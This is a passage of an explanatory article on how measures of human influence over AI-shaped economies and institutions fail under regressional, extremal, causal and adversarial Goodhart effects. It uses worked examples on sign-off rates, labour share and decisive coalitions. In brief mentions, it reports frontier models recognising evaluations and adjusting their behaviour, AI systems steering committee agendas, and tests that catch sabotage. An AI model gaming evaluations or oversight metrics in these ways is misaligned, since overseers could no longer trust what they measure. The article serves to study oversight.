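# How measures of human influence over society fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects

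## What human-influence indicators are and the four ways they can fail

A human-influence indicator is a figure that people use to judge how much say humans have over what an economy, a government or a culture produces. Examples include labour's share of national income, the share of popular content made by people rather than AI systems, and the sign-off rate, which is the share of AI-assisted decisions that a human formally approved. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they depended on human labour and cooperation, and that people could gradually lose their influence as AI removes that dependence, without any AI system seizing power. Because such a loss has no obvious date, people may notice it only if someone is measuring human influence.

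All of these figures are proxies. The measurer, meaning the regulator, auditor or board that acts on an indicator, cannot observe influence directly and uses something easier to count. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways proxies fail into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper concerns metrics in general. No published work appears to apply the four types to human-influence indicators, so matching a type to a sign-off rate or a labour share is an inference from the paper's definitions.

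### Influence, participation and adoption

Human influence over an outcome is how much that outcome would have changed if the people involved had judged or wanted differently. Suppose an AI system at a bank recommends for or against 1,000 loans a month, and a loan officer signs every decision. She reads the files and would refuse about 80 of the loans she now approves if she had a stricter view of acceptable debt, so her judgement affects those 80 outcomes. At a second bank, the officer signs from a list without opening the files. The same loans would be approved even if he held the stricter view, so his influence is close to zero.

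His judgement does not affect the outcome, even though he could have used his veto, because whether he uses it never depends on what he thinks about loans. The first officer may agree with the AI system all month, so that her override rate (the share of AI recommendations that a human rejected or changed) is zero, and still have influence, because she would have acted differently if she had thought differently.

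Two other quantities often stand in for influence. Human participation means a person was present, whether on the committee, in the approval chain or on the payroll. AI adoption means somebody used an AI system. Both banks have full participation and full adoption, so these measures can't be used to tell them apart.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) draws a similar distinction for operators of automated machinery. It separates role responsibility, the duties for which an operator answers to others, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to what happens. When the person and the machine have similar preferences, the operator's share of causal responsibility in the model depends mainly on how capable the machine is relative to the person. For some set-ups, ignoring timing, that share is the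 same whether the operator must approve each action or only watches and may step in, although a count of approvals would rate the two arrangements very differently. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a demonstration of the model, includes a case in which the automation dictates what the operator does and the operator's causal responsibility is zero.

People's own sense of how much they contribute can differ from the human share computed from observed behaviour, so asking them is not a safe substitute for computing it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the two as separate quantities.

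*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets conditions for measuring power when a person takes advice from an AI system. The measure must reflect how much someone steers outcomes, without giving them credit for lucky circumstances. The adviser's measured power must also be exactly zero when the advice has no causal effect. The sign-off rate fails the equivalent test for a human reviewer, because it can be 100% even when the reviewer's signature changes nothing.

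*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from a rival definition, power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. The two approaches will often give the same answer about an individual, but they can give different answers about society. Someone whose AI tools make a hundred new private projects possible has gained power in the capability sense but may have no more say over tax law than before. The paper did not investigate people's capability to affect other people's power, which is a large part of politics.

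Neither definition specifies whose influence counts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores effective human agency from 0 to 1 and notes that this score doesn't show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. A country run by a dozen people through AI systems might score well. The paper also describes a world where people keep formal authority after losing effective influence, and an indicator of participation would still be high there.

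### The indicators on offer

Kulveit and colleagues grouped their proposals by societal system. The right-hand column below, which lists what each figure measures most directly, is inferred from their wording.

| System | Proposed indicator | What it counts most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour share of GDP | Participation |
| Economy | AI share of GDP, as a category apart from labour and capital | Adoption |
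| Economy | Fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make; scale of unsupervised AI spending | Adoption, with some bearing on influence |
| Economy | Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centric industries | Adoption |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that people primarily created; changes in how culture passes between people | Participation |
| Culture | Prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI systems | Adoption |
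| Culture | Tests of AI systems' ability to affect emotions, persuade or create ideologies | AI capability |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it | A precondition of influence |
| Politics | Role of AI in legal processes, policy formation and security services | Adoption |
| Politics | Effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes | Influence |

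Only the last row concerns influence itself, and it is probably the hardest to quantify. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people measuring many of these systems lack external reference points, and they list as an open question how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence. By their account, the labour share has stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, so nobody has seen how much influence people keep in a rich economy where it is 20%.

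Adoption figures are the easiest indicators to collect but the hardest to interpret. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, argues that everyone could use AI to write all of their code without being disempowered in any important sense, and that many people would welcome it. The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* gathers useful indicators of AI's influence over societal functions, but AI systems can take on more work without an equal reduction in what people decide.

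In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) base their metrics on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach collective decisions. The metrics concern decisive coalitions, groups whose members, when they agree, can settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition.

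A committee of five people that decides by simple majority has 16 decisive coalitions: ten groups of three, five groups of four and the full committee. The ten groups of three are the minimal ones, and all their members are human. Moon and Boudreaux describe three mechanisms by which AI erodes human agency, and each affects this committee differently.

Under human disenfranchisement, people lose their seats. If two of the five members leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can carry a vote, so the minimal coalition size falls from three to two, and every coalition is still all-human. Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. If they take two of the original five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of size three, so an auditor who tracked only size would see no change. But only one of the ten is now all-human, while six include one AI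 system and three include both.

Agenda control is harder to detect. An AI system chooses which proposals reach the committee, but all five voters are still people. If the auditor looks only at the final vote, all three metrics have the same values as at the start. To detect the change, the auditor has to treat shortlisting as part of the decision. Passing any proposal then takes three people and the AI system, so the AI system belongs to every minimal coalition. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called this mechanism the most subtle of the three, because people would not know which options the AI had excluded. He would also monitor how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

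Coalition counts, at least in this simple version, record how people vote but not what influenced their votes. If five people always vote as their AI assistants advise, their coalitions still look entirely human. The end state in the RAND model, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, is also ambiguous, because that coalition could be one human autocrat or one AI system.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower field, AI research and development, in more practical detail. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. It focuses on the oversight gap, the oversight the process needs minus the oversight people achieve. It distinguishes both from oversight capacity, since a company can have the staff and tools to oversee its AI systems but leave them unused because of cost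 or negligence.

The 14 metrics fall into four groups. Five are experimental, such as how often the company's controls catch sabotage attempts by a deliberately subversive test system. Two rely on staff surveys, including one about AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Three are operational, such as the rate of defects in AI-generated work at each level of oversight. The other four are organisational and include researcher headcount and lists of what AI systems may do without human approval.

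The defect comparison comes closest to measuring influence, since a difference between reviewed and unreviewed work suggests that the review changed something. That difference is far from conclusive, because companies may well give riskier work more review. A permission list records only participation. Where it requires approval, the approver may study the case for an hour or click once. Chan and colleagues say that no single metric correlates perfectly with automation or its effects, and recommend reading several together. They also expect that companies could leave out weak results when publishing capability tests.

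### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning against trusting indicators that people act on comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published his paper, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", the following year.

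In the early 1970s, central banks began using the money supply to guide policy. Each tended to target the monetary aggregate with the most stable past relationship to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation. *Goodhart's law* (2018) says that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, most severely for the aggregates that banks had chosen as targets. The paper is a first-person account that a blog reposted without attribution, and it appears to be by Goodhart. It calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. It adds that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may hold back when they see the regulated party manipulating the outcome.

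Goodhart's law is about real relationships that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) distinguishes it on this basis from the familiar warning about spurious correlation. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, arguably before Goodhart, reached a related law through his work on evaluating social programmes. As Manheim and Garrabrant quote it, the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more the indicator attracts "corruption pressures" and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police department solves. A burglar caught in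 the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, which improved the rate, and some of those confessions were probably false. Goodhart's sentence covers the measurer's loss of information, but Campbell's adds that the thing measured gets worse. If a hospital counts signatures, for example, its doctors could end up signing more documents and reading them less carefully.

### The four types

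Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Goodhart's and Campbell's laws were informal, and Manheim and Garrabrant caution that their own categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. As an illustration, suppose a regulator oversees 200 hospitals where AI systems recommend treatments, and uses the sign-off rate as an indicator of doctors' influence over care.

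Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for high scores on a noisy indicator also selects for noise. If the regulator names the ten hospitals with the highest rates as models for the rest, some will be on the list because their software logs a signature whenever a doctor opens a record. As a group, the ten will have less human influence than their rates suggest.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when an indicator's relationship to influence changes at extreme values, outside the range where it was calibrated. A higher sign-off rate may have gone with more careful review between 50% and 80%, but at 99.9%, with one doctor signing 400 recommendations a shift, there may be hardly any careful review.

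Causal Goodhart occurs when the measurer's own intervention raises the indicator without raising influence. For example, the regulator makes a signature compulsory and every hospital reports 100%, but the doctors have no more time or information than before.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another party with its own goals exploits an indicator that it knows the measurer will use. For example, a hospital group that wants to employ fewer doctors could install a button that approves fifty AI recommendations at once, or stop classifying hard cases as AI-assisted so that they are left out of the calculation.

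### Selection, intervention and gaming

These failures can involve selection, intervention or gaming. Selection means picking cases by their indicator value, as when the regulator ranks the hospitals or sets a threshold and the hospitals carry on as before. Intervention means acting to change the value. Gaming means changing it to serve a goal that the measurer does not share. Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures. Causal failures require the measurer to intervene, and adversarial failures require someone else with a reason to act.

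Any of these histories could produce a sign-off rate of 98%, so the rate alone is not enough to identify the cause. The cause matters because the safeguards differ. For example, averaging over more months reduces noise but does not address the effect of a bulk-approval button.

In practice the acts overlap. Publishing a ranking is selection, but hospitals that expect next year's ranking have a reason to game it. Adversarial Goodhart also has no statistical mechanism of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant describe agents who achieve their goals by worsening the regressional effect, pushing a system into an extreme region or intervening on causes, so the type is defined by who acts and for whose goal. In their example of a teacher who changes test scores, the failure is causal if the teacher is the regulator, but the case is different if the teacher is an agent under somebody else's metric. A company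 board can be both regulator and agent, since it uses the sign-off rate to manage its own staff and reports the same figure to a regulator.

Another borderline case is drift, in which an indicator can leave its calibrated range because the economy changes around it, without any selection. The measurer misreads the indicator in the same way as in extremal Goodhart, but Manheim and Garrabrant tie that effect to selection pressure, so applying the term to drift stretches their definition a little.

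Different kinds of evidence can establish different types of failure. Theory can address all four because the modeller sets the true amount of influence, which real data sets almost never contain. Data observed over time are mostly useful for studying regressional and extremal failures. An analyst can check top-ranked cases against a later or better measurement, or see a relationship change shape, but will often struggle to separate the effect of a new rule from everything else that happened that year. Experiments suit the causal type because the experimenter can impose a review rule on some people and not on others, then compare their decisions.

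To establish that a failure is adversarial, somebody has to show that a party knew about the indicator and acted on it. This usually takes an investigator with access to documents, witnesses or records that the party did not control. With AI systems, researchers can instead build a task in which the reported figure and the real goal diverge, and observe which one the system pursues. Such tests may understate the problem because, as Chan and colleagues point out, frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

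## Theory of failure under selection: noise and extreme values

Manheim and Garrabrant start with a regulator and a system that has many possible states. Each state s has a true worth to the regulator, the goal G(s), and a value she can observe, the metric M(s). She doesn't know G, so she picks a threshold c and permits only the states in which M(s) is at least c. For human influence, the states could be firms, G the influence people have over each firm's decisions, and M the indicator of that influence. The regulator only chooses which firms pass, so this is selection without any intervention or gaming.

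### Noise at the top of a ranking

In the regressional model, M = G + noise, where M is the indicator, G is true influence, and the noise is normally distributed. Suppose true influence across 1,000 firms is also normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 on some index. The indicator adds independent noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, so it is right on average for any given firm.

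Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 100 + 100 = 200 and a standard deviation of about 14.1. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top firm reports about 96. Its expected true influence is only about 73, according to this formula:

E[G | M = m] = mean + k × (m − mean), where k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

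When G and M are jointly normal, the best prediction of G from M is a straight line with slope Cov(G, M) / Var(M). Since the noise is independent of influence, the covariance of G with G + noise is just the variance of G, which is 100. Var(M) is 200, so the slope k is 0.5. The top firm's score is 46 points above the mean, and half of that is 23, so its predicted influence is 50 + 23 = 73. The prediction attributes half of the excess to influence because influence and noise have the same spread here, and the total alone gives no reason to attribute more to either.

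The factor k depends on how noisy the indicator is:

| Standard deviation of the noise | k | Top firm reports about | Its expected influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 86 | 79 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 96 | 73 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 122 | 64 |

A noisier indicator produces a more impressive winner with less behind the score.

A pass mark has the same problem. If the regulator certifies every firm that scores at least 75, about 39 firms pass. Their scores average 81, but their true influence averages about 65, and only about four of them have a true influence of at least 75. About two other firms also have a true influence of at least 75 but fail because their noise was negative. A firm would need a score of 100 for its expected true influence to reach 75, and in most samples of 1,000 no firm scores that high.

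All of this can happen even when the indicator is unbiased. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that when someone picks the case with the highest estimate, the estimate for that case is no longer unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. In principle, the remedy is a Bayes estimate, such as the formula above, which pulls each score toward typical values by the right amount.

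If every firm has the same amount of noise, the correction doesn't change the ranking. The top scorer is still the best choice, although it is probably not the most influential firm. The most influential firm would typically have an influence of about 82 and a score of about 82, which would place it around eleventh by score. When noise differs between firms, the correction can change the order. A firm that scores 90 on an indicator with a noise standard deviation of 10 has expected influence of 70, while a firm that scores 85 with a standard deviation of 5 has expected influence of 78.

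In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, knowing the form of the noise helps even more. The true values have a variance of 1, and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. A score of 11 then almost certainly means a true value of 1, and a score of −8 a true value of 2. Somebody who knows this can remove nearly all the noise and will prefer the case that scored −8.

A regulator of human influence doesn't know k. To calculate it, she needs either the spread of true influence across firms, which nobody has observed, or a second indicator with independent errors. Demski and Garrabrant add that Bayes estimates are often too hard to compute, and can be trusted only if the real situation is among the possibilities the prior covers.

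### When a few errors are very large

In the 1,000-firm example, the errors are normally distributed, so huge ones almost never occur. Now suppose that the logging software at ten of the firms has a fault that adds 60 points to the indicator, whatever the firm's influence. The correlation between indicator and influence falls only from 0.71 to 0.65. But the faulty firms now take about nine of the top ten places, and the average true influence of the top ten drops from about 69 to the low 50s, little better than choosing ten firms at random. The average for the top hundred drops by only about one point. An auditor who checked the correlation and then chose the ten highest-scoring firms would not notice the fault.

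El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed the general case. They keep the model M = G + noise, select only the top fraction of scores, and calculate how the correlation between M and G within that fraction changes as it shrinks. This correlation depends mainly on the tail of the noise, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

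With normal noise, the correlation between the indicator and true influence fades toward zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. In the 1,000-firm example, it falls from 0.71 overall to about 0.38 among the top tenth and 0.30 among the top hundredth. The indicator is therefore a poor guide to which of the ten top-scoring firms is most influential. Stricter selection still raises average true influence, from 62 in the top hundred to 69 in the top ten.

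Power-law noise has a much heavier tail than normal noise. With normal noise, an error of more than four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one of more than two. With a power law whose density falls as x to the power −3.5, doubling the size of an error makes it less than six times rarer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang combined such noise with a goal that can only lie between 0 and 1. As selection tightened, the expected goal rose, then fell sharply, and finally returned to its value without selection. Over part of that range, the measure and the goal were negatively correlated, so among the firms that pass, those with higher scores tend to have less influence.

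The negative correlation arises because less influential firms, though less likely to pass the threshold, exceed it by more on average when they do. With this power law, an error known to be at least x has an expected size of about 1.67x. Suppose the threshold is 2. A firm with influence of 1 needs an error of at least 1 to pass, and if it passes, its expected score is about 2.67. A firm with influence of 0 needs an error of at least 2, and if it passes, its expected score is about 3.33.

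The paper covers several other combinations, each with noise that is independent of the goal:

| True goal | Noise | What happens as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation fades very slowly and the expected goal keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The expected goal rises, then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The expected goal rises, then falls back to the average |
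| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal | Correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the goal | Correlation becomes negative |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on safe selection when the noise has a heavy tail. With an overall correlation of 0.9, they advise against selecting anything narrower than the top 49%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no social indicator is likely to reach. This looks too strict as a general rule. In one of their cases, where both the goal and the noise follow power laws, the harmful effect appeared only at around the top one in four million, which is far more selective than picking the top firm out of 1,000.

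All of these results assume that the size of the errors does not depend on the goal, which is doubtful for human influence. Suppose a regulator ranks firms by approvals logged per reviewer per day. A reviewer who reads every file might log 40, while software that signs automatically can log 4,000. The enormous errors occur only where human influence is close to zero, so the top-ranked firms are the worst rather than merely average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that such dependence can make the expected goal fall without limit, even if the noise averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

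Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examined dependence between influence and noise in more detail. When the two are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, expected influence among firms scoring above a high threshold m grows in proportion to m, with the coefficient (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). With no covariance, this is the shrinkage factor k. For the least noisy indicator in the first table, a = 100 and b = 25, so k is 0.8. If more influential firms tend to have errors in their favour, with a correlation of 0.5, the coefficient falls to 0.71. If the correlation is −0.5, the coefficient is 1 and high scores need no correction. In either case, the correlation between indicator and influence approaches zero in the extreme tail.

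In another constructed example, the noise is heavy-tailed and large errors coincide with low values of the goal. The expected value of the goal then falls to its minimum as selection tightens and, surprisingly, falls faster when the noise has a lighter tail. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which cases have the large errors as well as how thick the tail is.

The same labels mean different things in the two papers. In the 2024 paper, Goodhart's law is "weak" if the correlation among top scores goes to about zero and "strong" if it becomes negative. In the 2025 paper, "strong" means the goal goes to its minimum, "weak" means it gets stuck below its maximum, and "benign" means the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum. The 1,000-firm example is benign in the 2025 sense. When the noise is independent and heavy-tailed and the goal is light-tailed, the effect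 can be strong under the 2024 definition but is weak under the 2025 one.

A regulator can't tell from a plot of her indicator whether its errors are heavy-tailed, because she sees only M. A few very high scores could mean that a few firms have exceptional human influence, in which case the indicator is excellent, or that a few have exceptional errors. The theorems don't establish whether errors in sign-off rates or labour statistics are heavy-tailed, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in real applications.

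### Two models of extremal failure

Demski and Garrabrant liken regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. They consider extremal failure harder to anticipate because it may show no signs while selection is weak.

Manheim and Garrabrant give two models, one of which they call "model insufficiency". In this model, a single relationship holds everywhere, but the measurer has learned a simplified version that is accurate only in the range she observed. Suppose a reviewer who handles x files a day changes the outcome in 0.2x − 0.002x² of them. That's 1.8 files at a workload of 10, 3.2 at 20 and 4.2 at 30. Beyond 50, the number declines because she is rushing. An auditor who has seen only workloads between 10 and 30 might draw a straight line through the two ends. The line is off by just 0.2 at 20 files, but at 100 files it predicts 12.6 changed outcomes when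 the true number is zero.

If the auditor uses files reviewed as her indicator and selects the departments with the highest figures, she tends to select those for which the squared term matters. More careful study could have prevented this, since the relationship was already curved in the observed range. But a slight curve is hard to detect in a limited range, particularly when the data are noisy.

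A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how large such an error can be. In it, a recommendation algorithm offers content to a user, asks whether she would like more or less of some quality, and adjusts. Her stated preference drifts toward whatever she has already seen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang scored 100,000 versions of the algorithm with a measure that underestimated this drift but was otherwise correct. Across all versions, the measure had a 0.8 correlation with the user's actual satisfaction. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best version's true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

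The other extremal model is a change of regime, where the relationship between M and G differs on either side of a boundary. Here G = M + x when M is at or below some value a, and G = M + y when M is above it. Even a measurer who has learned x perfectly cannot infer y from data below a.

A measure may stop tracking its target at extreme values because the instrument fails there. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design range, so that the reading no longer matches the damage. An influence indicator could have the same defect if, for example, its software records at most one change per file and so undercounts the changes made by reviewers who rewrite a recommendation completely. The process being measured may also behave differently at extremes. Wind speed has one relationship with height near the ground and another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even a perfectly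 accurate gauge wouldn't help somebody who assumed that the lower relationship continued upward.

### Labour's share before and after full automation

Labour's share of income may be subject to a change of regime. Take an economy with two tasks, one that only people can do and one that only AI can do. With L units of labour and A units of AI, output is

Output = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/A)

Neither input can replace the other. Output is zero without people and cannot exceed 2 with one unit of labour, however much AI there is.

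Suppose each unit of input is paid what one more unit would add to output, as in a competitive market. Differentiating output with respect to L gives the pay per unit of labour, 0.5 × Output² / L². Multiplying by L and dividing by Output gives labour's share, 0.5 × Output / L, which simplifies to A / (A + L). Labour's share therefore rises as AI input grows, because AI becomes abundant and cheap while human work stays scarce and all output still requires it.

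Then AI learns to do the human task as well as a person. With L = 1 and A = 9, there are now ten interchangeable units, and output is highest with five on each task. Output jumps to 5, and the human unit earns a tenth of it.

| AI input | Can AI do the human task? | Output | Labour's share | Labour's income | Output if people stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
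| 3 | No | 1.5 | 75% | 1.13 | 0 |
| 9 | No | 1.8 | 90% | 1.62 | 0 |
| 9 | Yes | 5.0 | 10% | 0.50 | 4.5 |

The last column matters because Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have much of their influence because economies and states need their labour. In the first three rows that dependence is complete, so it doesn't increase as the labour share rises from 50% to 90%. In the fourth row, output would fall by only a tenth if people stopped working. A regulator who used the labour share as her indicator would see it improve until the dependence was almost gone. If she ranked industries by labour share and left the top ones alone, those would be the industries with the most AI input per worker.

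This case fits extremal Goodhart only loosely, in that a relationship learned on one side of a boundary fails on the other. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula the boundary is a value of the metric, but here it is a level of AI capability, and a labour share of 90% doesn't itself trigger the failure. Bargaining power at work is also only one source of influence, and people who lose it might still vote or own the AI systems.

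How suddenly labour's share collapses also depends on an assumption. In the table, AI goes from useless at the human task to as good as a person in one step. Suppose instead that it improves gradually, with A still at 9. Just before AI starts doing any of the human task, a unit of AI earns 0.02 and a unit of labour earns 1.62, so using AI for that task becomes worthwhile once one unit can do just over 1% of a person's work. Labour's share falls to 74% when a unit of AI can do 4% of a person's work, and to 31% when it can do a quarter. The fall therefore starts while AI is still bad at the task, and a measurer might have years or only months to notice it, depending on how quickly AI improves.

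The rise in labour's share before full automation is a version of the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts toward the tasks where productivity lags. The example isolates this effect by holding the set of tasks AI can do fixed. Other models predict a different path. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI takes over more tasks as data accumulate, and when tasks are complements or weak substitutes, this expansion outweighs the Baumol effect, so capital's share grows. A regulator in that economy would see labour's share fall before full automation, which would give her some warning.

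Labour income may not follow labour's share either. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) considers a path on which the set of tasks that need people shrinks toward nothing. Labour income can survive on that path if AI makes the remaining human work productive enough, or capital accumulates fast enough, to offset the loss of tasks. Even in the two-task example, labour's income settles at 0.50 after full automation, however much AI is added, while its share keeps falling toward zero. People could be no poorer than at the start and still have almost no leverage through their work.

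### Research headcount and the last bottleneck

Chan and colleagues give a similar warning about one of their metrics for AI research and development, the number of human researchers. A falling headcount could be a sign of automation. But they expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so headcount could stay high or even rise as long as progress is limited by some activity that needs people, such as setting the direction of research. A regulator who took a stable headcount as proof of continued human oversight could be wrong just before that oversight mattered most.

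*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models production as a long list of tasks whose qualities multiply. One badly done task spoils the whole product, so it is worth doing the remaining tasks very well. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) traces the idea to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, citing a passage in which David Autor explains how automating some steps raises the value of the human ones. Gans and Goldfarb add that time is limited. A researcher with eight hours and four tasks has two hours for each. If machines take over three, she can spend all eight on the fourth, and her work on it now affects the value of everything the machines produce.

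In the model, labour income can therefore rise under partial automation. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that popular job-exposure indices, which add up each task's automation risk separately, will overstate how many people AI displaces when tasks depend on one another. *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes their result as reassuring about labour's share. That may be right while a human bottleneck remains, but rising pay for the last human task also gives firms a stronger reason to automate it.

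Automation in this model also comes in jumps. Automating one task changes the return to automating others, so a firm may automate a bundle of tasks at once even if the machines have improved smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) derives a similar result from a different mechanism, in which the benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the neighbouring steps, so that one system can run the whole chain without handing work back to a person. Most of the gain arrives only when AI quality crosses the threshold at which longer chains become worthwhile. If either model is right, headcount could stay flat through years of steady technical progress and then drop within one or two budget cycles, though neither paper makes that forecast about AI laboratories.

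Another metric from Chan and colleagues is the share of research spending that goes to computing rather than people. They treat a rising share as a possible sign of automation, while noting that bigger training runs or changes in chip prices could also raise it. The metric could also mislead in the opposite direction, by falling as AI input grows. In the two-task example, AI's share of income falls from 50% to 10% as AI input grows ninefold, and jumps to 90% only after the last task is automated. Research budgets may not behave like this, because a company can choose to spend more on computing whatever the return, and the example assumes competitive pricing, which is a strong assumption for a handful of laboratories.

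A count of automated tasks has a different weakness. If AI already does 49 of a laboratory's 50 research tasks, automating the last one moves the figure from 98% to 100%. Chan and colleagues warn that removing such a final bottleneck could dramatically accelerate AI progress while changing the metrics only slightly.

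## Theory of failure under intervention and gaming

A regulator who orders firms to change something, rather than only ranking them as they are, may also change the relationship that made her indicator useful, even if she understood that relationship perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant describe someone who uses a wind-speed model to decide where to build windmills. If they build enough windmills in one area, the wind slows down and the model no longer holds there.

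*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017), the forum post that introduced the four types, gives a test for causal failure. The failure goes away if the measurer picks cases that already have a high indicator value instead of causing the high value. For example, good basketball players tend to be tall, so someone looking for tall people could sensibly search a basketball team, but practising basketball does not make a person taller.

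### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three causal cases by what the regulator changes: a shared cause of the indicator and the goal, an intermediary between them, or the indicator itself.

Doctors' caseload could be a shared cause of the override rate and doctors' influence on treatment. A doctor with 20 patients a shift has time to disagree with the AI system and to shape the treatment, while a doctor with 60 has little time for either. The override rate then correlates with influence across hospitals. Suppose the effect of caseload has a variance of 100 on some scale, and the override rate and influence each add an independent error with a variance of 25. Their correlation is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8.

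Now the regulator caps caseloads. Hospitals become more alike, so the variance due to caseload falls to 25 and the correlation drops to 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.5. If every hospital had the same caseload, the correlation would be zero. The cap may have been an excellent policy that gave doctors more influence everywhere. But more of the remaining variation in override rates comes from other things, such as how often each hospital's AI system is wrong, so next year's ranking by override rate will be less useful. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which makes students' scores on two different tests less closely correlated. They note that the overall outcome need not be worse than before, but that pushing further on the same metric can be counterproductive.

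In the intermediary case, the goal affects the indicator through a third variable, and the regulator sets that variable directly. Suppose a city uses AI to draft its planning decisions and wants to know how much influence residents have. More people attend hearings when objections lead to changes in the plans, so the city counts the hours of public testimony. If the city then pays residents to attend, testimony goes up whether or not anyone listens to it, and the hours no longer contain information about residents' influence. This assumes that attendance has no effect on the plans. If a crowded hearing makes planners more careful, the payments could increase influence as well.

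In the third and simplest case, a regulator worried about AI-generated news could require a named human author on every article. The share of articles with a named human author would reach 100%, but the same people and systems would still decide what the articles contain.

### A rule that people must sign every decision

The sign-off rate can fail in the same way. Suppose reviewers at an agency have 4,000 minutes for 1,000 AI-assisted decisions. They spend ten minutes on each of 400 decisions, change 120 of those (30%), and sign all 400, so the sign-off rate is 40%. A new rule then requires a signature on all 1,000.

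A regulator who sees that 30% of signed decisions change might wrongly forecast 300 changes under the rule by treating the signature as the cause of the change, when ten minutes of reading led to both. The reviewers still have only 4,000 minutes, so they can spend four minutes on each decision. If the chance of a change is proportional to time spent, it falls from 30% to 12%, which gives 120 changes in 1,000 decisions. The sign-off rate rises from 40% to 100%, but the number of changed decisions stays the same.

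Next, a manager cuts each review to 30 seconds. The chance that a review changes the decision falls to 1.5%, so reviewers change 15 of the 1,000 decisions. The reviews take 500 minutes instead of 4,000, but the sign-off rate is still 100%. Investigators have also found very short reviews in practice.

A count of changed decisions leaves out the influence of a reviewer who reads a file and agrees with the AI system. That influence also depends on reading time, because she has to know the file well enough to notice anything she would object to.

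The result depends heavily on the assumption that changes are proportional to time. The next table compares that assumption with three alternatives. In the last row, reviewers had been choosing the riskiest 400 files, and ten minutes on any of the other 600 would lead to a change in only 5% of cases.

| How the chance of a change depends on reading time | 400 files, 10 minutes each | 1,000 files, 4 minutes each | 1,000 files, 30 seconds each |
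|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to time | 120 | 120 | 15 |
| Proportional to the square root of time | 120 | 190 | 67 |
| 30% with at least five minutes, otherwise zero | 120 | 0 | 0 |
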